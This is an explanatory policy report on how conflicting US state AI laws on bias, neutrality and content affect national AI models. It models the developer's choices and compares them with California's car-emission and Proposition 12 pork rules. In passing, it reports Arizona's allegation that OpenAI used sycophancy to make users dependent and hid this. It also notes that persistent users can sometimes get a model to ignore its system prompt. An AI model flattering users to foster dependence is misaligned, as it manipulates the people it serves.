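# How Conflicting State Laws on Bias, Neutrality and Content Shape the Values of National AI Models

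## State value mandates and the choices open to a developer

A state value mandate is a rule or official demand from an American state that affects what an AI model says, favours or refuses. These models are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from very large collections of text, and people use them to answer questions, draft documents and sort applications for jobs or loans. The firm that makes a model is its developer, and a firm or agency that uses it is a deployer. Most developers train one national model, which they offer in the same form to users in every state.

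States disagree about how a national AI model should behave. California's governor wants AI vendors to explain how they guard against bias, while the Idaho House has voted to bar state agencies from using models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality". A developer that sells in both states could keep a single model within what every state accepts, which often means saying less on disputed matters (a common-denominator model). It could apply the rules of its biggest or most demanding market everywhere (a largest-market standard). It could also make a separate version or setting for one state (a state variant), or withdraw its product from that state (exit). The choice depends largely on divisibility, meaning how cheaply a firm can make different versions of a product for different places and keep them apart.

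### Why states can regulate AI

State legislatures have a general power to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of their residents, and they do not need permission from Congress to regulate a new technology. Congress can displace state law with its own statute (preemption), but it has passed little on AI. In *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition*, the law firm Loeb & Loeb names only one major federal law specifically about AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The firm counts 44 states with at least one AI law. A proposal to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years failed in Congress in 2025.

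In December 2025, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order claims that state laws increasingly require firms "to embed ideological bias within models". It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and it threatens to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. As Loeb & Loeb point out, an executive order cannot itself invalidate a state statute.

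The order also called for a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The agency's July 2026 proposal treats a law like Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the agency lacks the power to preempt such laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the statement was still a proposal in late November 2026, and none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws was a statute.

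The Constitution also limits what states can require. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or burden it unduly. The Supreme Court narrowed this doctrine in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that the Court rejected a blanket rule against even-handed state laws that affect out-of-state interests. The vote was 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. By analogy, Idaho may be able to set terms for selling a model there even if the developer trained it in San Francisco. The First Amendment is a separate obstacle, because a rule about a model's output may be a rule about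 speech.

### Three forms of mandate

The most familiar kind of state value mandate is a statutory duty. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which became law in 2025, regulates the use of AI in the state and provides for civil penalties. Its rule on discrimination depends on the distinction, found throughout American law, between intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Intentional discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, while disparate impact means a worse outcome for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

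Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank job applicants. If a manager instructs the model to mark down women, the hospital discriminates intentionally. If the model instead marks down applicants with long gaps in employment, and more women than men have such gaps because they left work to raise children, the ranking has a disparate impact on women even though nobody mentioned sex.

The Texas act prohibits intentional discrimination. Unlike Colorado's act, it does not treat disparate impact alone as proof of a violation, as the law firm Moore & Van Allen explains in *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws*. Texas lawmakers had considered a wider standard in an earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, which defined algorithmic discrimination to include "unlawful differential treatment or impact".

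If a state must prove intent, a developer can defend itself with evidence of what its staff meant to do, such as instructions, design documents and test records. Someone has to measure outcomes for each group, and perhaps alter the model, if impact alone is enough. Executive Order 14365 objects that avoiding a "differential treatment or impact" may force a model to produce false results. That would be true if the gap between groups reflected a real difference in what the deployer is trying to predict. But if the gap came from a poor proxy, such as using career breaks to predict how well someone nurses, removing the proxy would make the ranking more accurate. Whether the objection holds depends on the task and the data, so neither side can settle it for all models at once.

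A state can also set conditions as a customer. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order directing a California agency to plan new contracting rules for AI. According to the governor's office in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), the state would vet companies partly on how they "attest and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, biased models and violations of civil rights and free speech. The law firm Akin Gump notes in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) that the order covers vendors anywhere in the country that seek California state contracts, but that it lacks the force of law and does not change existing contracts.

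The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 687* (2026) would have let state agencies buy or use only language models that vendors "developed and implemented" according to the principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A vendor that broke this rule would have had to pay for removing its product. StateScoop's *Idaho lawmakers consider banning pro-DEI chatbots inside state government* reports that the bill's sponsor could not explain how an agency would check compliance. The bill passed the House by 56 votes to 11 in March 2026 and went to a Senate committee, but did not become law.

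The third form is a demand by a state attorney general, who can usually act under consumer protection law that predates AI. In 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey cited the state's law on deceptive business practices, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. He asked whether the firms coached their systems to treat political viewpoints differently and requested all internal records on how they select or censor inputs. Missouri's legislature had not passed a law on how chatbots should rank presidents. Bailey's theory was that the firms had advertised neutrality and might not have delivered it.

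Attorneys general can sue as well as send letters. In October 2026 eight of them filed separate suits against OpenAI, mostly over harm to minors. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that they want civil penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until safeguards are in place. Among other claims, Arizona alleges that OpenAI used sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with its user, to make people dependent and hid this. Models learn sycophancy in training, so a court that accepted the claim would be using a statute that does not mention AI to rule on how a developer may shape a model's character.

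Few state laws directly prescribe the values a model is trained to have. The law firm Goodwin, in *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), sorts existing state laws into groups such as chatbot disclosure, protections for children, limits on AI therapy, automated decisions and the safety of the most advanced models. None of these groups consists of rules about which opinions a model should express. Idaho's bill came much closer to setting such rules than most laws now in force.

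Most state laws affect a model's values indirectly, probably most strongly through liability for outcomes. A bank that fears a claim over refused loans will ask its AI supplier for test results by race and sex, and a supplier that wants the contract will adjust its model until the results look acceptable, even though the legislature wrote no rule for training. Disclosure duties have a weaker effect. California requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, and a developer may drop a source it would rather not defend in public. Bans on content are more direct, though usually narrow. Oregon, for example, requires reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots (those that simulate a continuing relationship) from producing sexually explicit material for minors.

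Some of these duties do not require changes to the model. The FTC's proposal would treat undisclosed ideological steering as potential deception. The law firm Reed Smith, in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, interprets the proposal as allowing a company to avoid the charge by disclosing clearly and repeatedly that its system prioritizes certain objectives over what users expect. If state officials interpreted their own consumer laws the same way, a developer could address a complaint about bias through disclosure.

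### Where a developer can set a value

A model's answer to a disputed question depends on choices at several layers, and some are far easier to change than others. Developers publish few figures on what each layer costs, so this section ranks the choices by ease of change based mainly on how the methods work.

The deepest change a developer can make to a model's values is to its training data. In the first pass of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection and picks up attitudes and associations from it. Changing the collection means training again. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes general-purpose models as resource-intensive to produce. The expense makes sense because one model can serve many applications, and training on a separate collection for each of the fifty states would lose that saving. The results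 would also be hard to predict, since nobody can say with confidence which documents gave a model its view of a topic such as gun control.

After pretraining, the developer post-trains the model by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding some responses over others. Most of the model's tone, refusals and judgments take shape at this stage. A targeted round of post-training usually needs far less computing than pretraining, so a developer could make a version for a single state. Maintaining the versions would be the larger burden, because the developer has to test each one for safety and quality and repeat the tests whenever it updates the underlying model. A change aimed at one topic can also shift answers on others.

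The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, is much easier to change. A developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and can vary it by state if the developer knows where the user is. However, it controls the model's behavior less reliably. A model may follow an instruction in most conversations but drift from it in long ones, and persistent users can sometimes get the model to ignore it.

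An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's text and blocks or replaces anything that breaks a rule. A developer that has built one can easily turn it on for Oregon and off for Nevada. Filters work well for bans on identifiable content, such as sexual material shown to minors. They work poorly for requirements of balance, because a filter can block a slanted paragraph much more easily than it can replace it with a fair one. They also block some harmless text by mistake.

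The last layer is the deployer's settings. An employer that uses a model for hiring chooses which facts the model receives, what score an applicant needs for an interview and when a person reviews the result. The deployer generally knows which state it operates in, so it can easily adjust these settings to local law, and it bears most of the cost. A developer therefore has good reason to prefer state rules that deployers can satisfy with their settings.

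A law's wording can determine whether a developer can comply without retraining its model. A duty to show users a crisis hotline requires only a prompt or a filter. Idaho's phrase "developed and implemented" would have covered training as well, so a vendor that added an instruction for Idaho agencies to an unchanged model might still have been in breach.

### Nested, overlapping and contradictory mandates

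Two mandates are nested when meeting the stricter one also meets the other. Oregon requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take a break at least every three hours. If another state required a reminder every two hours, a chatbot that gave one every two hours would comply in both states.

Mandates overlap when each requires something the other does not, but one product can satisfy both. One state might require a chatbot to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, and another might require parental controls. Neither law is stricter than the other, and a developer that followed only one would violate the other. The developer has to comply with both, and the combined duties can exceed what any single legislature intended.

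If one state required every hiring model to be corrected for disparate impact and another banned the sale of any model corrected that way, no model could comply with both laws. California and Idaho have not reached this point, because California's order only calls for vendors to explain their safeguards and Idaho's bill failed. But the bill's list of unwelcome concepts included "disparate impact" and "unconscious or implicit bias", so had it passed, a vendor's answer to California could have been used as evidence against the vendor in Idaho.

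Let *A* be the set of model behaviours that one state accepts, and *B* the set that another accepts. The mandates are nested if one set contains the other, overlapping if the sets share some members but neither contains the other, and contradictory if they share none. A common-denominator model can use only behaviours that are in both sets.

Following the strictest state's law works only when mandates are nested, meaning that a model that meets the strictest one also meets the others. Limits on car exhaust are nested, because a car that meets the tightest limit is also legal in states with looser ones. The best-known theories of how one market's rules spread, by the political scientist David Vogel and the legal scholar Anu Bradford, rest largely on cases of this kind. Political neutrality mandates can't be ranked by strictness in the same way, because a model that moves closer to one state's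 idea of neutral may move away from another's.

Checking state laws two at a time can also miss conflicts. In a hypothetical case, a model can respond to a disputed question by declining to answer, presenting both sides, or stating a conclusion. State X prohibits only stating a conclusion. State Y prohibits only declining, which it considers evasion. State Z prohibits only presenting both sides, which it considers false balance. Any two of these states have one permitted response in common, but no response is legal in all three.

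### The developer's calculation

A simple formula captures the commercial side of the choice. For one year,

**net revenue = revenue from the states served − fixed cost of each state variant − loss from restriction**

The loss from restriction comes from customers who leave or pay less because the law has made the model worse for them, and it can be substantial. StateScoop cites academic research on political neutrality that describes refusing to answer as safe but less helpful.

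Now take a single state with a costly new rule. Let *R* be the developer's national revenue, *s* the state's share of it, *q* the fraction of revenue that the developer loses wherever it offers the restricted model, and *F* the yearly cost of a variant. Compared with a world without the rule, the developer gives up:

- *qR* if it restricts its one national model;
- *F* + *qsR* if it makes a state variant, because customers in that state get the restricted version either way;
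- *sR* if it exits.

The developer picks the option with the smallest loss. It prefers restricting its model nationwide to leaving a state when *q* is less than *s*, meaning the rule would drive away a smaller share of its business than the state provides. A variant beats a restricted national model when *F* is below *q*(1 − *s*)*R*, and it beats exit when *F* is below (1 − *q*)*sR*.

The following figures are invented. A developer has national revenue of $10 billion a year, and the restriction would cost it 2% of revenue wherever it applied. One state accounts for 12% of revenue, or $1.2 billion, and another for 0.5%, or $50 million. Restricting the national model to comply with either state's rule would cost $200 million. The table covers each state's rule separately.

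| Yearly cost of a variant | Best response to the 12% state | Best response to the 0.5% state |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | State variant (total cost $44 million) | State variant (total cost $21 million) |
| $100 million | State variant (total cost $124 million) | Exit (cost $50 million) |
| $300 million | Restricted national model (cost $200 million) | Exit (cost $50 million) |

In the large state, the developer builds a separate variant if it costs less than $176 million, and releases the restricted model nationwide if it costs more. In the small state, the developer builds a variant if it costs less than $49 million, and exits the state if it costs more. The small state's rule therefore never governs the national model in this example, whatever a variant costs.

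The developer would choose differently under a lighter rule. If the restriction cost only 0.1% of revenue, as a periodic reminder might, applying it nationwide would cost $10 million. The developer would then follow the small state's rule everywhere unless a separate version for that state would cost less than about $10 million. A state with half a percent of the market can therefore set a national standard if complying with it costs very little.

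States also gain by acting together. If twenty states of the smaller size adopted the same 2% rule, they would make up a tenth of the market and could share one variant. If a variant cost $100 million, the developer would withdraw from any one of these states that acted alone, but it would build the shared variant for all twenty. Bommasani and colleagues favour harmonised state rules because they lighten the burden on developers, and this example suggests that such rules also give small states bargaining power.

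When two states' mandates contradict each other, no single model can satisfy both, so the developer has to make a variant for one state or leave that state. With the figures above, it would normally build the national model to suit the larger state, and it would make a variant for the smaller state only if the variant cost less than $49 million.

*R* should strictly be revenue after the cost of serving customers, which makes exit somewhat cheaper than the table suggests. For a purchasing condition, the revenue at stake is only the state's contract, not all sales in the state. Idaho's bill grew out of a contract worth about $1 million a year with Recidiviz, a criminal-justice data firm. Few developers would retrain a model for that sum, and they could decline the contract and still serve other users in Idaho. A variant made for one state can also hurt sales elsewhere if customers there dislike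 what the developer agreed to do.

### Contesting the law or changing it

A developer can also challenge the rule in court. A lawsuit is worthwhile when *K* is less than *pM*, where *K* is the cost of the suit, *p* the chance of winning, and *M* what the developer would lose under its best alternative to suing. If a variant costs $100 million, *M* is $124 million for the large state in the example and $50 million for the small one. A $10 million suit would then be worthwhile if the chance of winning were above about 8% in the large state or 20% in the small one. The real thresholds are probably lower, since most laws last longer than a year and a victory may discourage other states from copying the rule.

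xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has been the readiest to sue. It challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as did the Justice Department, and the state rewrote the law before any court had ruled. In July 2026, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026), it sued Minnesota over a ban on technology that makes fake nude images.

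The same calculation applies to lobbying, except that when one firm pays to persuade a legislature to drop a bill, its competitors share the benefit. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the lobbying to others. Sometimes the federal government does the lobbying. Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, reports that a Utah bill modelled on laws in New York and California stalled after the White House sent lawmakers a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

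Developers would gain most from a federal statute that displaced state rules nationwide. The leading House bill, H.R. 9925, would do much less. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law, rules for deployers, protections for minors and state procurement. Purchasing conditions like those in California and Idaho would therefore survive, and demands like Missouri's probably would too, because they rest on ordinary consumer law.

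One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since called for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. That test works for nested mandates, because a court can tell that a reminder every two hours is more protective than one every three hours. It gives a court little help when one state requires correction for disparate impact, another forbids it, and each regards its own rule as the protective one.

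## California's rules for cars and pork

California's limits on car exhaust eventually shaped the cars sold in every state, but its rule on housing breeding pigs left most American pork unchanged. Meatpackers now keep a separate supply of pork that meets the rule for the places that require it. David Vogel's and Anu Bradford's theories of how one government's rules spread explain much of this difference.

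### The California effect and the Brussels effect

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, Vogel described the California effect and argued that trade can push standards upward. Many people had expected trade to cause a race to the bottom, with governments weakening their rules to attract business. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an essay collection that grew out of the book, describes the upward movement as a "race to the top". The mechanism is partly political. A carmaker that wants to sell in a strict market has to build a cleaner car for it. Once it has paid for the engineering, it has less reason to oppose the same limit elsewhere, and it may even support the limit because it would raise costs for rivals that have not yet made the investment.

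Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, made a related argument about the European Union, whose standards many companies follow worldwide. Bradford's theory has five conditions:

- The market is large enough that firms would rather comply than leave.
- The government has the regulatory capacity to write detailed rules and enforce them.
- It chooses strict rules.
- The rules apply to targets that cannot easily move away. Investors can shift their money abroad, but shoppers rarely move house to escape a product standard.
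- Production is non-divisible, meaning that a firm finds it impossible or too expensive to keep separate versions for separate markets.

The first four conditions explain why a firm obeys a rule in the market that made it, and non-divisibility explains why the firm then obeys it everywhere. Sometimes the law prevents a firm from acting differently in different markets. When European regulators blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal between these two American companies collapsed worldwide, because they could not merge in one country and remain separate in another. More often, the obstacle is technical, or a second production line costs too much.

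Statistical tests give the theory mixed support. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence that developing countries that export cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined industry spending on pollution reduction in American states between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. The two results are compatible because a car has to meet California's limits before a dealer can sell it there, while a steel mill in Ohio can sell to California without meeting the state's limits on factory smoke.

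### Car exhaust and the federal waiver

California's power over car exhaust depends on an exception in federal law. In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a federal court opinion of September 2026, Howell traces the exception to 1967. Carmakers feared that rules would differ from state to state, so Congress stopped states from setting their own emission limits for new vehicles. It exempted California, which had started its own statewide program a decade earlier.

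To use the exemption, California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. It must determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse only if that determination is arbitrary, if California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards conflict with a federal provision on vehicle standards. The agency has granted more than 100 waivers and denied only one in full.

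In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's vehicle standards, provided they copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia now follow at least some of them. Howell cites a California estimate that states following the standards account for 39.7% of new car and light truck registrations and 25.4% of heavy vehicles.

These provisions limit how much state rules can differ. California's rules, taken together, must be at least as protective as the federal ones, so a car that meets them will generally meet the federal rules too. Other states may depart from the federal rules only by copying California's, so carmakers never face a third set. No comparable federal law requires states' rules for AI models to match one of two templates.

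The California effect took decades to produce a single national car. From the 1970s into the 1990s, manufacturers sold many models in a California version and a federal version, often called a 49-state car. The California version might have extra exhaust equipment, a different engine tune or a different engine altogether. In 1980, for example, the Chevrolet Corvette sold in California had a smaller V8 than the one sold elsewhere, because the standard engine lacked California certification. Carmakers could afford to make both versions because most of the car stayed the same.

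Carmakers had less reason to build separate versions for California as more states adopted its limits and federal limits moved closer to them. Under a voluntary program that began in the late 1990s, carmakers agreed to sell cleaner cars in the Northeast and then nationwide, while several northeastern states agreed to hold off on California's rules. In 2014 the EPA adopted limits that closely matched California's newest ones, partly so that manufacturers could sell the same vehicles in all 50 states. Federal policy, as well as the size of California's market, therefore led carmakers to sell one version nationwide.

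Federal regulators had borrowed from California before. Howell notes that the first federal emission standards came largely from the state, and California required onboard diagnostic systems in 1988, two years before Congress did. This is the second half of Vogel's mechanism, in which the standard spreads through other governments' laws as well as companies' decisions.

Some of California's vehicle rules are less likely to spread this way. A rule that a certain share of sales must be electric applies to the mix of vehicles a company sells in the state, so the company can comply by sending more electric cars to California and more gasoline cars to Texas, without changing either design. A limit on exhaust, by contrast, applies to each car, and a manufacturer can meet it by redesigning the model.

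Congress acted against both kinds of rule in 2025 by voting to cancel three waivers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). One allowed California to phase out sales of new gasoline cars by 2035, another to require a rising share of zero-emission trucks, and the third to tighten limits on nitrogen oxides. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it cancel recent agency rules quickly and without a Senate filibuster, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that a waiver is not a rule. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said that some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge" (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*).

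In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers, granted between 2009 and 2024, and in July it sent two more. On September 2 Judge Howell blocked the agency from sending the first four for repeal while California's lawsuit continued. Those four cover cars, trucks, and lawn and garden equipment. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that if the administration succeeds, California will be barred indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions. Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards* reports that the EPA said it was considering an immediate appeal.

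Carmakers could return to building separate versions of their cars if California keeps its powers. ARY News' *US automakers caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle* reports that Congress has ended penalties for missing federal fuel-efficiency standards and that the EPA has overturned the scientific finding behind its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. The further federal rules fall below California's, the more a carmaker can save by building a cheaper car for the other states.

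### Proposition 12 and the split market for pork

In November 2018, about 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12. For pork, the measure requires that each breeding sow have at least 24 square feet and enough room to turn around freely. It applies to uncooked cuts such as chops, ribs and bacon, wherever the pig was raised, but exempts sausage, ground pork and cooked products. The law reflects a moral view about how farmers should treat animals. Inspectors can measure a car's exhaust, but they can't tell from a pork chop whether the sow was kept in a crate, so the state has to rely on farm inspections and paperwork.

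California raises less than 0.1% of American hogs but eats about 13% of the pork consumed in the country, according to *Written Testimony of Ms. Holly Cook* (Cook, 2025). Cook is an economist at the National Pork Producers Council, the trade group that fought the law in court. She estimates that supplying California takes about 700,000 sows, or 12% of the national breeding herd of 6 million.

The industry could have converted the whole herd or only the part that serves California. The federal agriculture department estimates that refitting or rebuilding barns costs an average of $3,500 to $4,500 per sow, according to the committee chairman at the House Committee on Agriculture's hearing *An Examination of the Implications of Proposition 12* (2025). At those prices, converting every sow would cost $21 billion to $27 billion, while converting the 700,000 that serve California would cost roughly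 $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion. These totals are rough because farms that already keep sows in groups can convert for much less. Still, a single national standard would be cheaper only if keeping the two kinds of pork apart were extremely expensive.

Packers already knew how to keep compliant and noncompliant pigs apart. *Lessons About Proposition 12 from Recent Pork Producer Visits* (Elizabeth Cox, 2022) describes trips to ten sow farms for California's agriculture department, which enforces Proposition 12. None of the farms kept compliant and noncompliant sows on the same site. Piglets from a compliant farm went to one designated weaning farm and then together to one finishing farm, which made them easier to trace.

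The slaughterhouses processed compliant and ordinary hogs at different times. They ran compliant hogs on certain days or at the start of a shift, and some scheduled a staff break before switching to ordinary hogs. They tagged the first and last animal in each group and tattooed every hog with a code that identified its source farm. Once cut, the meat was tracked with separate product codes. The plants had developed these methods for other premium lines, including pork raised without antibiotics, so California's rule added one more category to an existing system.

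The share of farms that have converted is uncertain. Yarrow (2025), in *New USDA data shows California's animal welfare law increased pork prices*, reports that the agriculture department found 27% of producers had invested, or were working to invest, in complying. That figure includes unfinished projects and producers that convert only a few of their barns. *Large and Small Producers Swing Behind Prop 12*, by the campaign group Center for Humane Economy, reports that Smithfield has said some of its sow farms comply. Smithfield controls about a quarter of American pork sales and is a leading opponent of the law.

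Lwin, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices*, found that pork complying with Proposition 12 averaged 5.3% of reported wholesale volume from January 2024 to January 2026 and peaked at about 7.2%. Federal economists had estimated in 2024 that California's demand for the covered cuts equaled about 5% to 6% of national pork production. Compliant supply thus grew to about the size of California's demand, though some of it went to Massachusetts, which has a similar law.

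The premium farmers receive helps explain why supply stopped there. In a study Cook cites, a new 4,800-sow operation with extra space would break even with a premium of $4.67 to $7.93 per weaned pig, but would need $14.93 to $19.58 to be as profitable as one with conventional stalls. Lwin and colleagues' figures imply that farmers received about $10 per compliant hog. At that premium, a farmer who can convert cheaply may switch, but someone planning a new barn would usually do better with stalls.

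### What happened to pork prices

Before the law took effect, economists at the University of California, Davis predicted that covered pork would eventually cost Californians 7.7% more and that they would buy 6.3% less of it. Three later studies of supermarket scanner data all found a much larger price increase.

The earliest study appeared alongside Sumner and Lee (2024), in *The Regulatory Path of Proposition 12 From the 2018 Vote*. For that study, Hannah Hawkins, Shawn Arita and Seth Meyer of the federal agriculture department compared prices before and after July 1, 2023, when the rules partly took effect. They subtracted the change in the rest of the country from the change in California, a method known as difference-in-differences. The price of bacon, for instance, rose by $1.28 a pound in California and $0.24 elsewhere. They attributed the remaining $1.04, or 16% of the old California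 price, to the law. The average effect across covered products was 20%.

This study ended in February 2024, when compliant pork was still scarce, so the increase might have been temporary. *California Retail Pork Prices and Consumption* (Lwin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to June 2025 and, using the same general method, estimated a 23.7% price increase and a 20.9% fall in purchases for the four main covered cuts. The effect did not fade from year to year. The 2026 study by Lwin, Keller and colleagues compared the 18 months before July 2023 with the two years after full enforcement began in January 2024. It left Massachusetts out of the comparison group because that state has a similar law. California's price gap with the other states widened by 72.7 cents a pound.

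For each cut of pork, the first two columns of the table show estimated price effects in percent, and the last shows the change, in percentage points, in how much more Californians paid than shoppers elsewhere.

| Product | Data to February 2024 | Data to June 2025 | Data to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loins | 41% | 32.4% | 31.8 points |
| Ribs | 17% | 22.0% | 21.9 points |
| Shoulders | 17% | 18.5% | 16.3 points |
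| Bacon | 16% | 12.9% | 16.2 points |
| Fresh ham | 20% | not estimated | 13.8 points |
| Sausage (exempt) | not estimated | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

The sausage results are the best evidence that the law caused the increase. If Californian shops had raised prices for an unrelated reason, such as higher wages or rent, sausage should also have become relatively more expensive. However, Faunalytics' *Are Welfare Laws Reshaping U.S. Animal Product Production And Trade?* notes that critics cannot check the private retail data, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories such as "bacon" hide differences in brand and quality.

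Politicians often cite a much weaker figure. At the 2025 House hearing, the chairman said that California's pork prices had risen 18.7% in a year, compared with 6.3% nationally. Yarrow reports that the California increase was measured from June 2024 to June 2025. The law was fully in force on both dates, so the figure cannot measure the effect of introducing it.

Most of the extra cost arose after the meat left the packing plant. In the 2026 study, the wholesale premium for compliant pork widened by 24.2 cents a pound, a third of the increase in California's retail price. Shoppers in California and Massachusetts spent an extra $403.1 million over about two years. Farmers received 30.2% of this, packers kept 15.7%, and the remaining 54.1% arose between the plant and the shop. The study does not establish how much of that 54.1% was the cost of separating products and how much was retail profit.

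People outside the two states probably paid little. Sumner and Lee calculate that even a 20% fall in California's demand for covered pork would reduce demand across the North American market by less than 2%, which might lower prices elsewhere slightly. When a market splits, residents of the state with the rule bear most of its cost, whereas selling only the restricted product everywhere would have spread that cost across the country.

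The split also gave farmers who had converted a reason to defend California's law. Bob Brubaker, a Pennsylvania farmer who converted a sow barn, wrote to the House committee that a repeal would "unravel our business model". Vogel's theory predicts that firms that have paid to comply will defend the rule. But these farmers profit from the premium that Californians pay, which would probably shrink if every farm had to convert, so they can defend the law without wanting their own state to copy it.

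### National Pork Producers Council v. Ross

The pork producers challenged Proposition 12 under the dormant Commerce Clause. They conceded that the law treats farmers inside and outside California alike, so they could not use the doctrine's strongest protection, which is against laws that favor local business. The Supreme Court rejected their two other arguments in May 2023.

The producers' main argument concerned extraterritoriality, the idea that a state may not regulate business beyond its borders. The Court had previously struck down laws that tied the price of beer or liquor in one state to its price in others. The producers read those cases as an almost automatic ban on any state law whose practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. No justice accepted this reading. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that the older cases concerned states trying to favor their own consumers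 or businesses, and that many ordinary state laws affect conduct in other states.

A state still can't tie in-state prices to those charged elsewhere in order to benefit its own residents, or directly regulate transactions wholly outside its borders between people with no connection to it. An Idaho law governing how a model answers people in Oregon would therefore be more open to challenge than one limited to sales in Idaho.

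The producers' other argument used the Pike test, named after a 1970 case over Arizona's order that a melon grower pack its cantaloupes inside the state. Under this test, a court upholds an even-handed law unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The challenger has to show a substantial burden before the court weighs it against the benefits.

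The Court ruled 5–4 that the case could not continue, but the five justices in the majority disagreed about why. Gorsuch and Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges have no way to weigh an economic cost against a moral benefit such as the humane treatment of animals. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan kept the Pike balancing test but joined Gorsuch and Thomas in finding that the producers had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Barrett thought they had. Chief Justice John Roberts and three others agreed with her and would have sent the case back for a lower court to apply the test. So five justices considered the alleged burden substantial, and six would keep the Pike test for future cases.

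The burden that pork producers alleged depended largely on whether packers could keep California's pork separate from the rest. In a passage that Sumner and Lee quote, the producers claimed that packers scatter the cuts from each hog so widely that farmers outside California would have to comply with Proposition 12 or leave the business. That has not happened. About 95% of reported wholesale pork still moves through ordinary channels, and packers trace the rest. A developer that makes the same argument about a model, as xAI did in its Commerce Clause claim against Colorado, can expect a court to ask whether it could serve the state with a separate version.

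The producers did gain time. Sumner and Lee write that the state and federal court cases, along with other complications, delayed the pork rules by two years, and that many farms put off major investments until the Supreme Court ruled. A lawsuit can therefore be worth its cost even if the company eventually loses. The decision formula given earlier leaves out this value of delay.

In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a later challenge from Iowa's pork producers (Penn State Center for Agricultural and Shale Law, 2025), and the industry has concentrated on Congress. The National Pork Producers Council's *2026 Agriculture Stakeholder Proposition 12 Letter to House Ag Leadership* (2026) urged lawmakers to keep Section 12006, a provision against Proposition 12, in the farm bill. An earlier version of the provision would have let states set housing standards as a condition of sale only for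 animals raised within their own borders. A similar federal law for AI would let California regulate models trained in San Francisco but not those trained in Texas.

### Bradford's conditions applied to a language model

California has about 12% of the country's population, and the size of its market gives it influence over carmakers. Even so, they stopped making separate versions of their cars for California only after other states had copied its rules and federal limits had moved closer to California's.

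Regulatory capacity is harder to establish. California can measure exhaust with instruments and trace pork through accredited certifiers, but there is no comparable way to test whether a model is politically neutral. States can more easily enforce narrow rules, such as a required crisis hotline. A rule about how a developer trains its model is hard to enforce for the same reason as Proposition 12, because an inspector cannot tell from the finished product how it was made and needs records from the developer.

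The condition that targets cannot move away mostly holds. A developer can relocate its offices, but its Ohio users remain in the state, and a law that regulates sales there still applies. Purchasing conditions are the exception because a developer can decline the contract.

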